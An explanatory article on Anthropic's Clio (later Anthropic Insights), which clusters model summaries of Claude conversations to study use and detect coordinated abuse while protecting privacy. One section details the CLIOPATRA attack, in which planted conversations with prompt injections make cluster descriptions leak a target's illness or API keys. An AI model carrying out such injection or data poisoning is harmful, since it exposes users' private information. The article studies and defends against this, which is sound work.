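# Anthropic's Clio: studying real-world AI use for safety while protecting privacy

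## What is Clio, and how does it turn conversations into patterns?

Clio is a system that Anthropic, the company behind the AI assistant Claude, uses to study what people do with Claude. It draws a large sample of conversations, has Claude models summarise each one, and groups similar summaries. Analysts see the groups, each with a title, a short description and a count. In ordinary research, they never see the conversations.

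The companies that run AI assistants hold the best record of how people use them, but by 2024 they had published very little of it. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) give four reasons in *Clio*, the paper that introduced the system. First, users type personal and business secrets into their chats, so studying the chats can conflict with protecting users' privacy. Second, reviewing transcripts is repetitive and can expose reviewers to distressing material. Third, competitors can learn about a company's customers from its usage figures, which gives the company a reason to keep them private even when publishing them would benefit the public. Fourth, users send millions of messages a day, more than any team could read.

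Outside researchers did have some public datasets. The most relevant to Clio is WildChat, about a million conversations collected by offering free access to two OpenAI models. What people did with that free access may differ from what customers do with a commercial assistant. Pre-release tests, such as benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), can only find problems that someone thought to look for. Tamkin and colleagues wanted a bottom-up tool that let an analyst start with no hypothesis and see what groups of conversations emerged.

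Alex Tamkin proposed the idea for Clio, led the project and built the first prototype with Deep Ganguli. Miles McCain built the version that could handle large volumes and ran most of the experiments. All 21 authors worked at Anthropic, so the paper reports the company's tests of its own system. The name is short for "Claude insights and observations". Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the announcement published on 12 December 2024, likens the system to Google Trends, which shows what a population searches for without showing anybody's searches. As the paper acknowledges, other groups had already built software that clusters and summarises large collections of text. Clio's new step was to run such software on the direct traffic of a major AI assistant.

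Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. It uses the new name in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026), a post about a pilot with outside researchers, and in *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (October 2026), for which it ran the tool on 250,000 conversations from a single week.

### From a sample to a set of clusters

The settings below come from the 2024 version. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the same basic steps, though the models used can change.

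A Clio run starts with a sample, usually a random one, of conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer app. Anthropic can pick conversations at random, which gives short and long ones the same chance of selection. Or it can pick individual replies by Claude at random and include the conversation around each, which favours long conversations because they contain more replies. An analyst can narrow the sample by having a model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation, and Clio then keeps only the ones that get a yes.

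Clio then extracts facets, each of which is one question answered about every conversation in the sample. Ordinary code can answer some of these questions, such as how many turns the conversation had. For others, a model has to read the transcript, such as what language it is in, what the user wants, and what task the assistant is being asked to do. In 2024 that model was Claude 3 Haiku, which was small and cheap. It had to answer open-ended questions in English, whatever the language of the conversation, in at most two sentences.

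Clio applies the first of its four privacy layers at this step. The prompt instructs the model to leave out all proper nouns and any identifying details, such as names, locations and phone numbers, but to be specific about harmful or sensitive subjects. The summary should therefore still show what the conversation was about.

To group thousands of short summaries, Clio measures how similar they are using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Clio uses a publicly available embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, which turns each summary into 768 numbers. These numbers act as the coordinates of a point in 768-dimensional space. Requests for help with a broken dishwasher and a leaking washing machine would be near each other in this space, even though their wording differs.

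Clio embeds the summary rather than the conversation, so which conversations count as similar depends on the facet question. Two chats about tax law will be close together if the question is about topic, but may be far apart if it is about the user's prompting style.

Clio groups the summaries using k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into k clusters. It starts with k provisional centres and assigns each point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its points, reassigns the points, and repeats these steps until little changes. The aim is to minimize the sum of ‖x − μ(x)‖² over all summaries, where x is the embedding of a summary and μ(x) is the centre of its cluster. Anthropic chooses k beforehand, scaling it with the size of the sample, sometimes to many thousands. It keeps the exact values secret because abusers could use them to work out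 how much coordinated activity could pass without forming its own cluster.

K-means always returns k clusters, whether or not the data falls naturally into k groups. Tamkin and colleagues describe the range of conversation types as continuous, but say that k-means works "surprisingly well" for marking out neighbourhoods within it. The borders between clusters are therefore partly arbitrary. Anthropic warned in 2026 that two runs on the same data will produce different clusterings, and that a small difference in size between two clusters may be noise. K-means also puts each conversation in exactly one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics.

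The second privacy layer is a minimum cluster size. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few distinct accounts. It checks both because one person who came back hundreds of times to discuss the same divorce could fill a cluster alone. Tamkin and colleagues do not publish the minimum. In *Clio*, a post on his weblog, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) reported a goal of at least 1,000 users per cluster. The paper's cost estimate assumes clusters of 100 conversations, which seems inconsistent with a 1,000-user minimum, so the figure is probably an aim rather than a fixed rule. By 2026 Anthropic was also merging some undersized clusters, which keeps their contents but can put unrelated activities under one description.

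### Titles, levels and maps

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, then gives each cluster a name of at most ten words and a two-sentence description. The model gets 50 summaries drawn at random from the cluster and, for contrast, the 50 summaries from other clusters that lie closest to its centre. Without the contrasting summaries, it might name a cluster about high-school mathematics "Help with homework", even when the neighbouring clusters are about homework too.

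The third privacy layer repeats the first at this higher level by instructing the model to keep private information out of the title and description. In the fourth, another prompted model, the privacy auditor, scores each finished title and description from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). A score of 3 passes, and means that the details might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. Clio removes clusters that score 1 or 2. Tamkin and colleagues count small groups and organisations as private too, down to a village of 100 people or a business of 15.

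All four layers apply when Clio is used for research. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes a separate version for safety work, which omits the minimum cluster size and the final audit. A small number of authorised staff can link that version's results back to individual accounts.

A large run can produce thousands of clusters, too many to scan as a list, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It embeds the clusters' titles and descriptions and uses k-means again to sort them into neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters, small enough for a model to consider together. Claude proposes broader headings for each neighbourhood. It then merges duplicate headings across neighbourhoods, assigns every cluster to the heading that fits best, and renames each heading to match the clusters assigned to it. Clio repeats this procedure, one level at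 a time, until the number of top headings is manageable.

The levels shrink by a constant ratio. If there are n_base clusters at the bottom, n_top at the top and L levels in all, the target number at each level follows

n_l / n_(l−1) = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1)).

For a three-level hierarchy with 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top, the ratio between levels is (10/1,000)^(1/2), or one tenth. The middle level should therefore have about 100 clusters, though the model has some freedom to produce more or fewer. Tamkin and colleagues also tried standard hierarchical clustering algorithms, which don't need a language model to write the headings, but found the results worse.

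Analysts can browse the results as a tree or a map. The tree shows the hierarchy as nested headings that open into narrower ones. The map uses an algorithm called UMAP to reduce the 768 dimensions to two, keeping similar clusters close together as far as possible. This layout has no effect on the counts. Analysts can colour the map by any other facet, for instance to see where Spanish is common or where Claude often refused, and can check how a cluster has grown or shrunk over time.

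### One conversation on its way up

Tamkin and colleagues illustrate the process with public conversations from WildChat. In one, a user asks about Jailbreak, a game on the Roblox platform. The user wants to know why their crew would play ranked three-against-three matches when the top crews are online rather than when they are offline. The user asks not to hear about "skill improvement", writing the phrase in mocking alternating capitals.

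Clio summarizes the conversation as a request for reasons, beyond generic skill improvement, why the crew might want to play ranked matches against top crews. The summary keeps most of the question but omits the comparison between playing when the top crews are online and playing when they are absent. It also includes the word "Jailbreak", although the prompt forbids proper nouns. The word identifies nobody in this case, and it no longer appears by the next step.

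The conversation then goes into a base cluster titled "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings", which is a fair label. The level above is "Analyze competitive gaming and sports business strategies". The top level is "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment", which is too broad for a reader to tell that it includes a Roblox player asking for advice. Other examples in the set lose detail in the same way. A question about metaphysics and a question about reducing the processor load of training a language model both end up under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". Each assignment is defensible given the level below it, but a little detail is lost each time, so the base clusters are much more informative than the headings above them.

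### Cost and accuracy in the 2024 tests

Having a model read every conversation was inexpensive in 2024. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run of 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. Facet extraction accounted for $45.00 of that because it is the only step that handles full transcripts. Naming the clusters cost $3.75, and building the hierarchy cost six cents. The estimate assumed conversations averaging 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) and a single open-ended facet, so a study with several questions would have cost more. It is now mainly of historical interest because it used prices for models that Anthropic has long since replaced.

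To measure Clio's accuracy, the researchers first checked its stages one at a time by hand. Raters compared 200 conversations with their summaries. Half were a random sample, and half had been flagged by Anthropic's safety systems as possibly harmful. The raters judged 96% of the summaries accurate (98% for the flagged conversations and 93% for the random ones). The errors came mostly from long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. This makes a mixed conversation look worse than it was, which may suit someone looking for abuse but would mislead someone measuring ordinary use.

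The raters then reviewed 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 clusters. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there, often for subtle reasons. For example, a request to analyse a stock was grouped with business case studies. Titles were accurate for 99% of the clusters from random conversations and 96% of those from flagged ones. The inaccurate titles for flagged clusters were usually too generic about the type of harm. In a review of 1,094 assignments higher up the hierarchy, 97% of the headings were accurate.

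Checking stages separately can miss errors that build on each other, so the authors also ran the whole pipeline on conversations whose topics they already knew. They wrote 20 broad categories by hand, such as financial planning. Claude then invented narrower subjects within each category and wrote 19,476 synthetic conversations about them in 15 languages, varying the length and tone. Clio summarised and clustered these conversations without seeing the categories, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, against 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

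Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 synthetic conversations, which covered 18 concerning subjects, including drug manufacture and academic cheating. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness, which affected both how it processed such material and how well it wrote the test conversations. Some categories also overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

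These are good results, but the test was easier than real traffic. Claude wrote each chat to fit a chosen subject, while real users move from one subject to another. The scoring was also coarse, because a chat in the wrong small cluster still counted as correct if that cluster went to the right one of the 20 categories. Clio was also given the categories. When it generated its own, the headings were mostly sensible, but a significant share of the questions about geopolitics went under a heading that combined complex topics with troubleshooting technology.

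Anthropic pointed out in 2026 that the accuracy figures in the original paper cover only facets about the topic of a conversation. Nobody had validated facets that ask Claude to judge how the assistant behaved or how the user felt, and the company says researchers should not cite the published figures in support of them. The 2024 paper does separately test one kind of judgement. Claude and human reviewers rated the same 200 conversations from 1 to 5 for potential harm, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. This shows that Claude could sort conversations by how worrying they looked, but the result does not extend to questions about sycophancy or frustration.

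### What people used Claude for in late 2024

Clio's first large result came from a million conversations on the free and Pro tiers of Claude.ai, drawn between 17 and 24 October 2024. In the list that Willison reproduced, the largest category was web and mobile app development (10.4%), followed by content creation and communication (9.2%), academic research and writing (7.2%), and education and career development (7.1%). The ten largest categories made up about 61% of the sample. The rest was spread across many smaller uses, and Anthropic mentions dream interpretation, crossword hints and requests to count the r's in "strawberry".

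Usage also varied by language. In a separate sample, Japanese and Chinese conversations involved elder care more often than average, and Willison notes that Chinese conversations involved writing crime and mystery fiction at 4.4 times the base rate.

These findings describe consumer use in the autumn of 2024. The sample left out business customers and developers who reach Claude through its programming interface, so it probably understates commercial use. The findings do confirm that the public datasets had been a poor substitute for data from Claude.ai. When Anthropic ran Clio on WildChat, one of those datasets, a large share of the conversations were requests for prompts to use in Midjourney, an image generator. That use is not among the ten largest categories on Claude.ai.

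## What does Clio show about safety that benchmarks do not?

People who write safety tests before a release have to guess what users will ask, and they can guess wrong. Tamkin and colleagues argue that studying real use can reveal problems nobody predicted, and that developers can then use those problems to design new tests and safeguards. They present Clio as a complement to pre-release testing, which they still consider crucial.

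Anthropic's election tests show what that older method does well. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes 600 prompts, half of them harmful requests, such as for election misinformation, and half legitimate. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. Scores fell to 94% and 90% in longer simulated conversations that copied the tactics of influence operations (coordinated efforts to sway the public with fake personas or content). Anthropic also removed the safeguards to test whether its models could run such an operation alone. Only Opus 4.7 and another model, Mythos Preview, completed more than half the tasks.

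A tester knows the right response to each prompt and can try the same prompts on several models before any user is at risk, so Clio could not have produced these results. But a perfect score on 600 prompts does not show how often people make such requests, or how Claude would handle a request unlike any of them. Anthropic based the prompts on how people talk to Claude about elections, so even this benchmark depended on some knowledge of real use.

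Testing before release also misses problems that arise only later. When France called snap elections in the summer of 2024, Claude could not give accurate information about their timing because its training data ended in April. According to Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024), the fix was to tell both Claude and its users more clearly where its knowledge stopped. Anthropic does not credit Clio with finding this problem.

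### Abuse spread across many accounts

Coordinated abuse provides the best evidence for the argument. In one case, Clio found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for keywords on the same topic, which website owners use to rank higher in search results. No individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts and concluded that they belonged to an automated network using the free version of Claude.ai to generate spam. Anthropic removed the accounts because its rules forbid such coordinated abuse.

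No test of Claude's answers would have caught this abuse, because supplying keywords was the right response to each ordinary request for them. The abuse became visible only when someone looked at many conversations together, so safety classifiers, which automatically flag individual conversations as possible violations, would also have missed it.

Clio can find coordinated accounts even when their prompts are worded differently, because it compares summaries of what each user wanted. Abusers can evade string matching, a simpler method that searches for the same text in many places, by rewording their prompts. Suppose hundreds of accounts ask for keywords about mattresses, some with a bulleted template and others in a chatty paragraph. Their prompts may share few phrases, but their summaries will be almost the same, so Clio will tend to group them. Tamkin and colleagues report that several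 of the real attempts used formats that could have evaded string matching, though they do not specify which.

In another case, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic's rules already prohibited the content, so a classifier could in principle have flagged each conversation. Clio added evidence that the accounts were working together. Anthropic does not generally remove an account for a single violation of its rule on explicit content, but it removed these because they were coordinated.

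Clio also drew attention to heavy traffic from several accounts that turned out to be reselling access to Claude without permission. This case is weaker evidence that grouping by meaning helps, because the paper does not explain what made the traffic suspicious, and a simple count of messages per account might also have flagged it.

In all three cases, a small number of authorised staff reviewed the suspicious cluster before Anthropic removed any accounts. Anthropic said at the time that it took no automated action based on clusters alone. A typical cluster includes a few conversations that don't belong there, so an automatic ban could have removed the account of a shop owner who wanted keywords on the same topic as the spammers.

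The paper does not report how many accounts were involved or how many suspicious clusters turned out to be innocent. The cases therefore show that Clio can find coordinated abuse, but not how much it misses or how much time staff spend on false leads.

### How safety use differs from research use

Clio's research settings could have hidden some of this abuse, so Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster size and the privacy auditor when it uses Clio for safety work. An investigator may be looking for only a few accounts, which the minimum cluster size could hide, and a description that the auditor would remove might point to the victim of a harassment campaign.

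The few authorised staff who can trace results to accounts can also open example conversations from a cluster. Safety runs also cover more traffic, including some from developers who use Claude's programming interface. This wider access creates privacy risks that research use avoids, but it makes mistakes easier to catch. In research use, a badly worded question can lead Clio to put conversations into misleading categories, and Anthropic acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. In safety use, an investigator who doubts a cluster can check some of its conversations.

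The two uses overlap somewhat. When a research run reveals a cluster of people breaking the rules, Anthropic's standard practice is to pass the aggregated data to its Safeguards team.

### New capabilities and the 2024 election

Anthropic has also used Clio when it expected surprises. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop. The company had mapped the risks and red-teamed the system, but assumed it had missed something. It had Claude pick out conversations in which the model was operating a computer, then ran Clio on a large sample of them. Tamkin and colleagues report that staff used the results to refine safety measures and act against some accounts. They don't describe any specific harm that the earlier testing had missed, so this case adds little evidence that Clio found something new.

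In the months before the 2024 US general election, Claude screened conversations by answering whether each one related to US politics, voting, democratic participation or the election "at all (even if only loosely)". A question this broad can find problems that its author did not anticipate. Clio clustered the conversations that passed, and staff reviewed the clusters. Most of the uses the paper names were harmless, such as explaining the US political system. For some clusters, staff ran Clio again, did a limited reading of conversations and, where they thought it justified, removed accounts.

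Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules at the time already prohibited. Although this was a known problem, the finding is useful because the violations were mostly more mundane than the flood of AI disinformation people had feared before the election. Anthropic counted about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide over the year, including warnings as well as bans for some repeat violators. It does not say how many of them began with Clio.

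### The 2026 midterms

Anthropic repeated the exercise before the midterm elections of November 2026, and this time it published an estimate of how often conversations broke its election rules. It analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and reported the results as shares of US conversations on Claude.ai. The table converts these shares into counts, assuming that all 250,000 were a simple random sample of US conversations. If some came from other countries, the counts would be lower.

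| Type of conversation | Share | Conversations out of 250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | 14,375 |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | 1,275 |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | 25 |
| Breaking the election rules | 0.002% | 5 |

The last figure therefore rests on about five conversations, so a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about a third of the reported rate to more than twice it. Errors by the model matter even more than chance. If Claude wrongly labelled one ordinary conversation in 10,000 as a violation, a sample of this size would produce 25 false alarms, five times the number reported. The result is good evidence that obvious violations were rare that week, but it can't support a precise rate.

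The violation rate also depends on which conversations are counted. The five violations are one in 50,000 of all the conversations, but about one in 250 of those about elections.

The 2026 figure does not show an improvement on 2024. The 2024 rules banned campaigning, which accounted for most of the violations. By April 2026, Anthropic counted creating campaign content as a legitimate request in its election tests. Some of what the company removed in 2024 might therefore have been acceptable two years later.

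A single week in the autumn was also a poor guide to how people used Claude during the election itself. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting, about ten times the share in the earlier sample. The company says misuse "remained rare". Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood, but they were much more likely to ask for help choosing in less prominent contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures.

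That finding could lead to a better benchmark. In April, Anthropic tested whether Claude would search the web when asked about candidates, voting procedures, polling, election dates and key races. The later usage data suggests that obscure races deserve attention too, because voters rely on Claude more in those races and may find less information elsewhere to check its answers.

### Finding mistakes in the safety classifiers

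Clio can also test Anthropic's other safeguards. Tamkin and colleagues took 500,000 Claude.ai conversations from 31 October to 13 November 2024 and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet give each one a concern score from 1 (completely benign) to 5 (extremely concerning). They then compared the average score in each cluster with the share of its conversations that the safety classifiers had flagged.

The two measures had a Pearson correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line increase. Squaring this gives 0.50, so each measure accounts for about half the variation in the other. The researchers were most interested in the clusters where the two disagreed. A high concern score with few flags suggests that the classifiers are missing something, and a low score with many flags suggests false alarms.

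The false alarms included requests for help with résumés. Tamkin and colleagues suspect the classifiers reacted to the personal details in these documents, because Anthropic's rules prohibit using Claude to target or track people. The classifiers also flagged harmless programming questions related to security or networking, and conversations about choosing a profile picture. They often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, which are full of weapons, attacks and damage.

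The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit content. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and only 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes.

These examples are good evidence that observed use can suggest new tests. Someone building a test set for a classifier would probably include bomb-making instructions, but might not think of a paladin with a flaming sword. Clusters also make such errors easier to act on. One wrongly flagged résumé could be a fluke, but a cluster of them gives engineers a specific fault to fix and similar cases to test. The paper does not report how much the classifiers improved afterwards.

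The audit treats Claude's concern scores as the correct answers, which is an important weakness. Those scores had agreed well with human ratings, but on only 200 conversations. If Claude and the classifiers both failed to recognise some type of harm, a cluster of those conversations would have a low score and few flags, so the comparison would not reveal the failure.

Some of the role-play in that cluster may have been within the rules, so the 31% figure does not mean that the classifiers missed 69% of the violations there. If the classifiers missed a violation, the user still may not have gotten what they wanted, because Claude may have refused and Anthropic ran other classifiers that the audit did not cover.

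### What Clio can miss

Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it is badly suited to finding a single catastrophic misuse. If one person asked for help with a biological weapon, k-means would assign the conversation to some cluster, perhaps a large one about microbiology. The cluster's title would describe the other conversations, so an analyst would have no reason to look further. Turning off the minimum cluster size doesn't solve this, because there are no similar conversations to group it with. A classifier that checks every conversation is more likely to catch it.

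For similar reasons, Clio cannot prove that a type of abuse is absent. Its summary of a long conversation might leave out the harmful part, or an abuser might make each request look different. Tamkin and colleagues also point out that Clio cannot establish what a user intends. Someone can lie about their purpose, or split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests and send them to different companies' models.

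Clio can't track what happens outside the chat. It can count requests for campaign material, but it can't show whether anyone published the material or whether it changed a vote. Answering those questions would require surveys and other studies of people's behaviour.

Clio excludes conversations from business customers with zero-retention agreements, under which Anthropic does not keep their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a system in September that addresses this kind of gap. The system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, checks for misuse while the data stays in cloud storage that the customer controls. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported its public beta in November.

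### Why clusters can exaggerate harm

Clio can also make ordinary conversations look worse than they are. In guidance published in August 2026, Anthropic warned that cluster descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because Claude is prompted to treat clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour as "slightly preferred". This suits an investigator, who would rather check a few false leads than miss a real one, but it is a problem for a researcher who takes the descriptions literally.

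Claude adds to the effect because, when asked to describe harm, it tends to name some problem, even a minor one, and the cluster's title can then make that problem sound more serious. In Anthropic's examples, legal guidance becomes "uncredentialed legal advice" and agreement with a user becomes "uncritical sycophancy". A correct answer without caveats may be labeled "overconfidence". Titles also tend to reflect the most worrying conversations in a cluster, so a typical conversation may be milder than the title suggests.

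The wording of a facet can lead Claude to report problems that do not exist. If a researcher asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a fault in every one, including those where it behaved well. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a facet about the user's attitude to running. Because reading is a stationary activity, Claude might conclude that a person who asked for book recommendations dislikes running. Anthropic recommends letting Claude answer that nothing is notable, or using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations before clustering them. The concern score in the 2024 audit avoided this problem because a harmless conversation could score 1.

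To measure how common a harm is, Anthropic recommends having a model sort conversations into fixed categories and count them, rather than using open-ended clusters. Clusters can then be used to see what each category contains. A cluster called "uncritical sycophancy" with 2,000 conversations would be a reason to investigate, but would not show that Claude had been sycophantic 2,000 times.

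## How well does Clio protect the people whose conversations it reads?

Anthropic's main evidence comes from the privacy auditor, a prompted model that scores text from 1 to 5. Tamkin and colleagues ran it on text from three stages of the pipeline to measure how much private information remained after each. A request for advice on the user's own résumé scores 1. A request for a jingle for a start-up called Golden Gate Widgets and Gadgets scores 2, because it identifies a small organisation. An email inviting relatives to Springfield, Ohio, scores 3, which is a pass. A question about lists and sets in Python scores 5.

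About 10% of raw conversations failed with a score of 1 or 2. After summarisation the share fell to about 1.5%, and no cluster description scored below 4. The paper's text gives the sample as 5,000 conversations, but its table of data sources gives 25,000. The sample size affects how strong the cluster result is, because there are far fewer clusters than conversations. If each cluster held 100 conversations, there would be either 50 clusters or 250. Finding no failures is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6% if there were 50 clusters, or about 1.2% if there were 250.

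The researchers also tested the auditor on 1,237 real cluster descriptions, after adding fictional private details, such as names and addresses, to about half of them. The auditor classified 98% correctly. This shows that it can detect inserted private details, but is weaker evidence that it can detect details that identify a person only in combination.

A deeper problem is that Claude models both remove the private information and measure how much is left. They write the summaries and descriptions and audit the results, so they may well miss the same leaks. Suppose three layers each miss one leak in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, one leak in 1,000 gets past all three, but if they all miss the same leaks, one in ten does. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the layers' failures could coincide. Their test also used ordinary traffic, so it measured accidental leaks and not what a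 determined attacker could extract.

### An attack with planted conversations

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, built such an attack. They released the paper in March 2026, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted it for its 2026 meeting. Their attacker already knows a little about someone and wants to learn a private fact, such as what illness they have. The attacker plants conversations that resemble the one this person probably had with Claude, so that Clio puts them in the same cluster. The planted conversations also contain instructions aimed at Clio's models, a technique called prompt injection. If the attack works, the cluster's description reveals the illness, and the attacker recognises the cluster from the details they already knew. The minimum cluster size offers little protection, because the planted conversations count towards it.

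The researchers attacked a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. They wrote 100 synthetic medical chats and targeted each in turn, mixing it with 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of possible diseases. For comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 guessed the disease from the same facts without seeing Clio's output, and was right 22% of the time.

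The table shows the results for versions of Clio built on four families of models. The second column covers an attacker who always answers and uses a language model to interpret the clusters. The last two columns cover a simpler, more cautious attacker who answers only when a cluster clearly matches the target and names a disease.

| Models running Clio | Correct when always answering | Targets the cautious attacker answered for | Correct among those answers |
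|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's claim that the attack extracts medical histories from "up to 65%" of chats matches the result for the Qwen version. Anthropic runs Clio on Claude, where the attack worked least well. Even with Claude, the cautious attacker learned the diseases of 17 people out of 100 and made no mistakes. Guessing would have been right for only about four of those 17.

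The leak began with the first privacy layer. Claude Haiku 3, which wrote the summaries in the Claude version, left the person's gender in 53% of them, the disease in 49% and the age in 22%. It is debatable whether naming the disease is a failure, since Clio prompts the model to describe sensitive subjects specifically and a medical summary without the illness would be of little use. Annamalai and colleagues reply that Anthropic promised privacy in a broader sense than leaving out names. They also tried the attack on API keys, which work like passwords for software, and recovered them from 56 of 100 chats. Those chats included an instruction to reproduce the key exactly, which probably made it easier to extract.

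The main experiments skipped the privacy auditor, so the researchers tested it separately on 163 clusters that had revealed a disease. It flagged none of them and gave more than half a perfect 5. Using a stronger model as the auditor did not help. The auditor sees only the description, so it can't account for what a reader already knows. A description of a woman in her forties with a kidney infection could fit a great many people, which makes a high score reasonable on the auditor's scale, but the attacker already knows which woman to look for and needs only the name of the illness.

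The attack worked less often on larger datasets. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it exposed 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Anthropic has run Clio on larger samples, such as 250,000 conversations for the midterms and about 2.3 million for its 2024 comparison of languages, so the rate in practice might be even lower. But the 2% were still real leaks, and the attacker could tell which answers to trust.

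### Anthropic's answer

Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness to Anthropic, which acknowledged the general risk but commented on how feasible the attack would be. In August 2026, Anthropic published a threat model, a statement of which attackers its data releases should withstand. Anthropic adopted the UK data-protection regulator's idea of a "motivated intruder", a competent person who uses any publicly available resource to identify someone. It assumes that the intruder knows how Clio works, has the best available AI models and can search social media and public records. An attack counts as successful if it links someone to their use of Claude, reveals a sensitive fact about them, or exposes a small group or an organisation's secrets.

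Anthropic gave an earlier version of this document to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, along with the clusters it planned to publish from its pilot with outside researchers. The lab had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits. It identified no users, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description echoed distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy violation, since nobody could connect the project's use to a particular person. It still plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster "substantially" and to make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive wording.

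The audit is good evidence that an outsider would struggle to identify anyone from those clusters. It does not test the *CLIOPATRA* attack, because the lab received finished clusters and could not plant anything in the data used to make them.

Anthropic thinks planting conversations is possible but would take effort "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to act or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to survive random sampling, form a large enough cluster, and pass automated and human review. The automated review is the weakest part of this argument, given how the auditor performed. Human review might do better. The researchers built a version of the attack with harmless-looking descriptions, which worked almost as often as the original with Claude, but they did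 not test whether human reviewers would spot it.

Annamalai and colleagues respond that opening Clio to outside researchers creates the kind of informed attacker that Anthropic considers unlikely. A researcher, or someone they know, could learn a study's design in advance and have a motive to plant conversations. Anthropic reviews each design and tests it on WildChat first. These checks could expose a suspicious question, but they would not stop someone from planting conversations to exploit an innocent one.

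Much of the dispute depends on what share of conversations Clio samples, which Anthropic does not publish. Every *CLIOPATRA* experiment included the target's chat in the data. If a real study sampled one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would need to create about 50,000 conversations to get 50 into the sample. An automated network might manage that, but it couldn't raise the one-in-1,000 chance that the target's own conversation would be selected. If the attack succeeded 2% of the time when that conversation was selected, its overall chance of success would be one in 50,000.

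The attack is more plausible under other assumptions. A study of a narrow subject might sample one relevant conversation in ten, in which case the attacker would need to plant only about 500 conversations, and the chance of success would rise to one in 500. Frequent users are also more exposed. Even at the lower sampling rate, someone who discussed an illness in 100 separate conversations would have almost a 10% chance of having at least one sampled.

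Raising the minimum cluster size from 50 to 500 would help in two ways. The attacker would need to plant ten times as many conversations. The target's summary would also have a one-in-ten chance of reaching the model that describes the cluster, because in the 2024 design that model is given only 50 of the cluster's summaries.

Anthropic is therefore probably right that this is a poor way to attack a specific person. But the protection comes largely from the volume of traffic and the sampling rate, which users can't check, and much less from the filters Anthropic tested in 2024.

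### What a mathematical guarantee would add

Differential privacy offers protection that does not depend on a model recognising private information. It limits how much one record can change what a system publishes, usually by adding random noise. A system M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one conversation, and any set of possible outputs E,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

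Smaller values of ε (epsilon) give stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. With δ at zero and ε at 0.04, including someone's conversation can raise the probability of any published result by at most about 4%. At ε = 1, it can multiply the probability by up to about 2.7. The limit applies to any dataset D, so it holds whatever an attacker knows and however many conversations they plant.

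Tamkin and colleagues considered such guarantees difficult to apply to Clio's rich descriptions. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) showed one way to do it in *URANIA*. Their system, developed at Google, adds noise when it chooses cluster centres and counts each cluster's members. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a prepared list, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the description receives only the most common keywords, so an instruction hidden in a conversation never reaches it.

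Urania's privacy protections reduce the detail in its results. Liu and colleagues compared it with a simplified version of Clio on a public dataset. At the loosest privacy setting, Urania captured 72% of the topics that the simplified Clio found, and at the strictest only 8%. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strictest setting had a total ε of about 5, which allows one conversation to make a result almost 150 times as likely. A model acting as judge usually preferred Urania's descriptions, so the remaining clusters were readable. But the loss of so many topics would matter a great deal to an analyst searching for a problem nobody had predicted.

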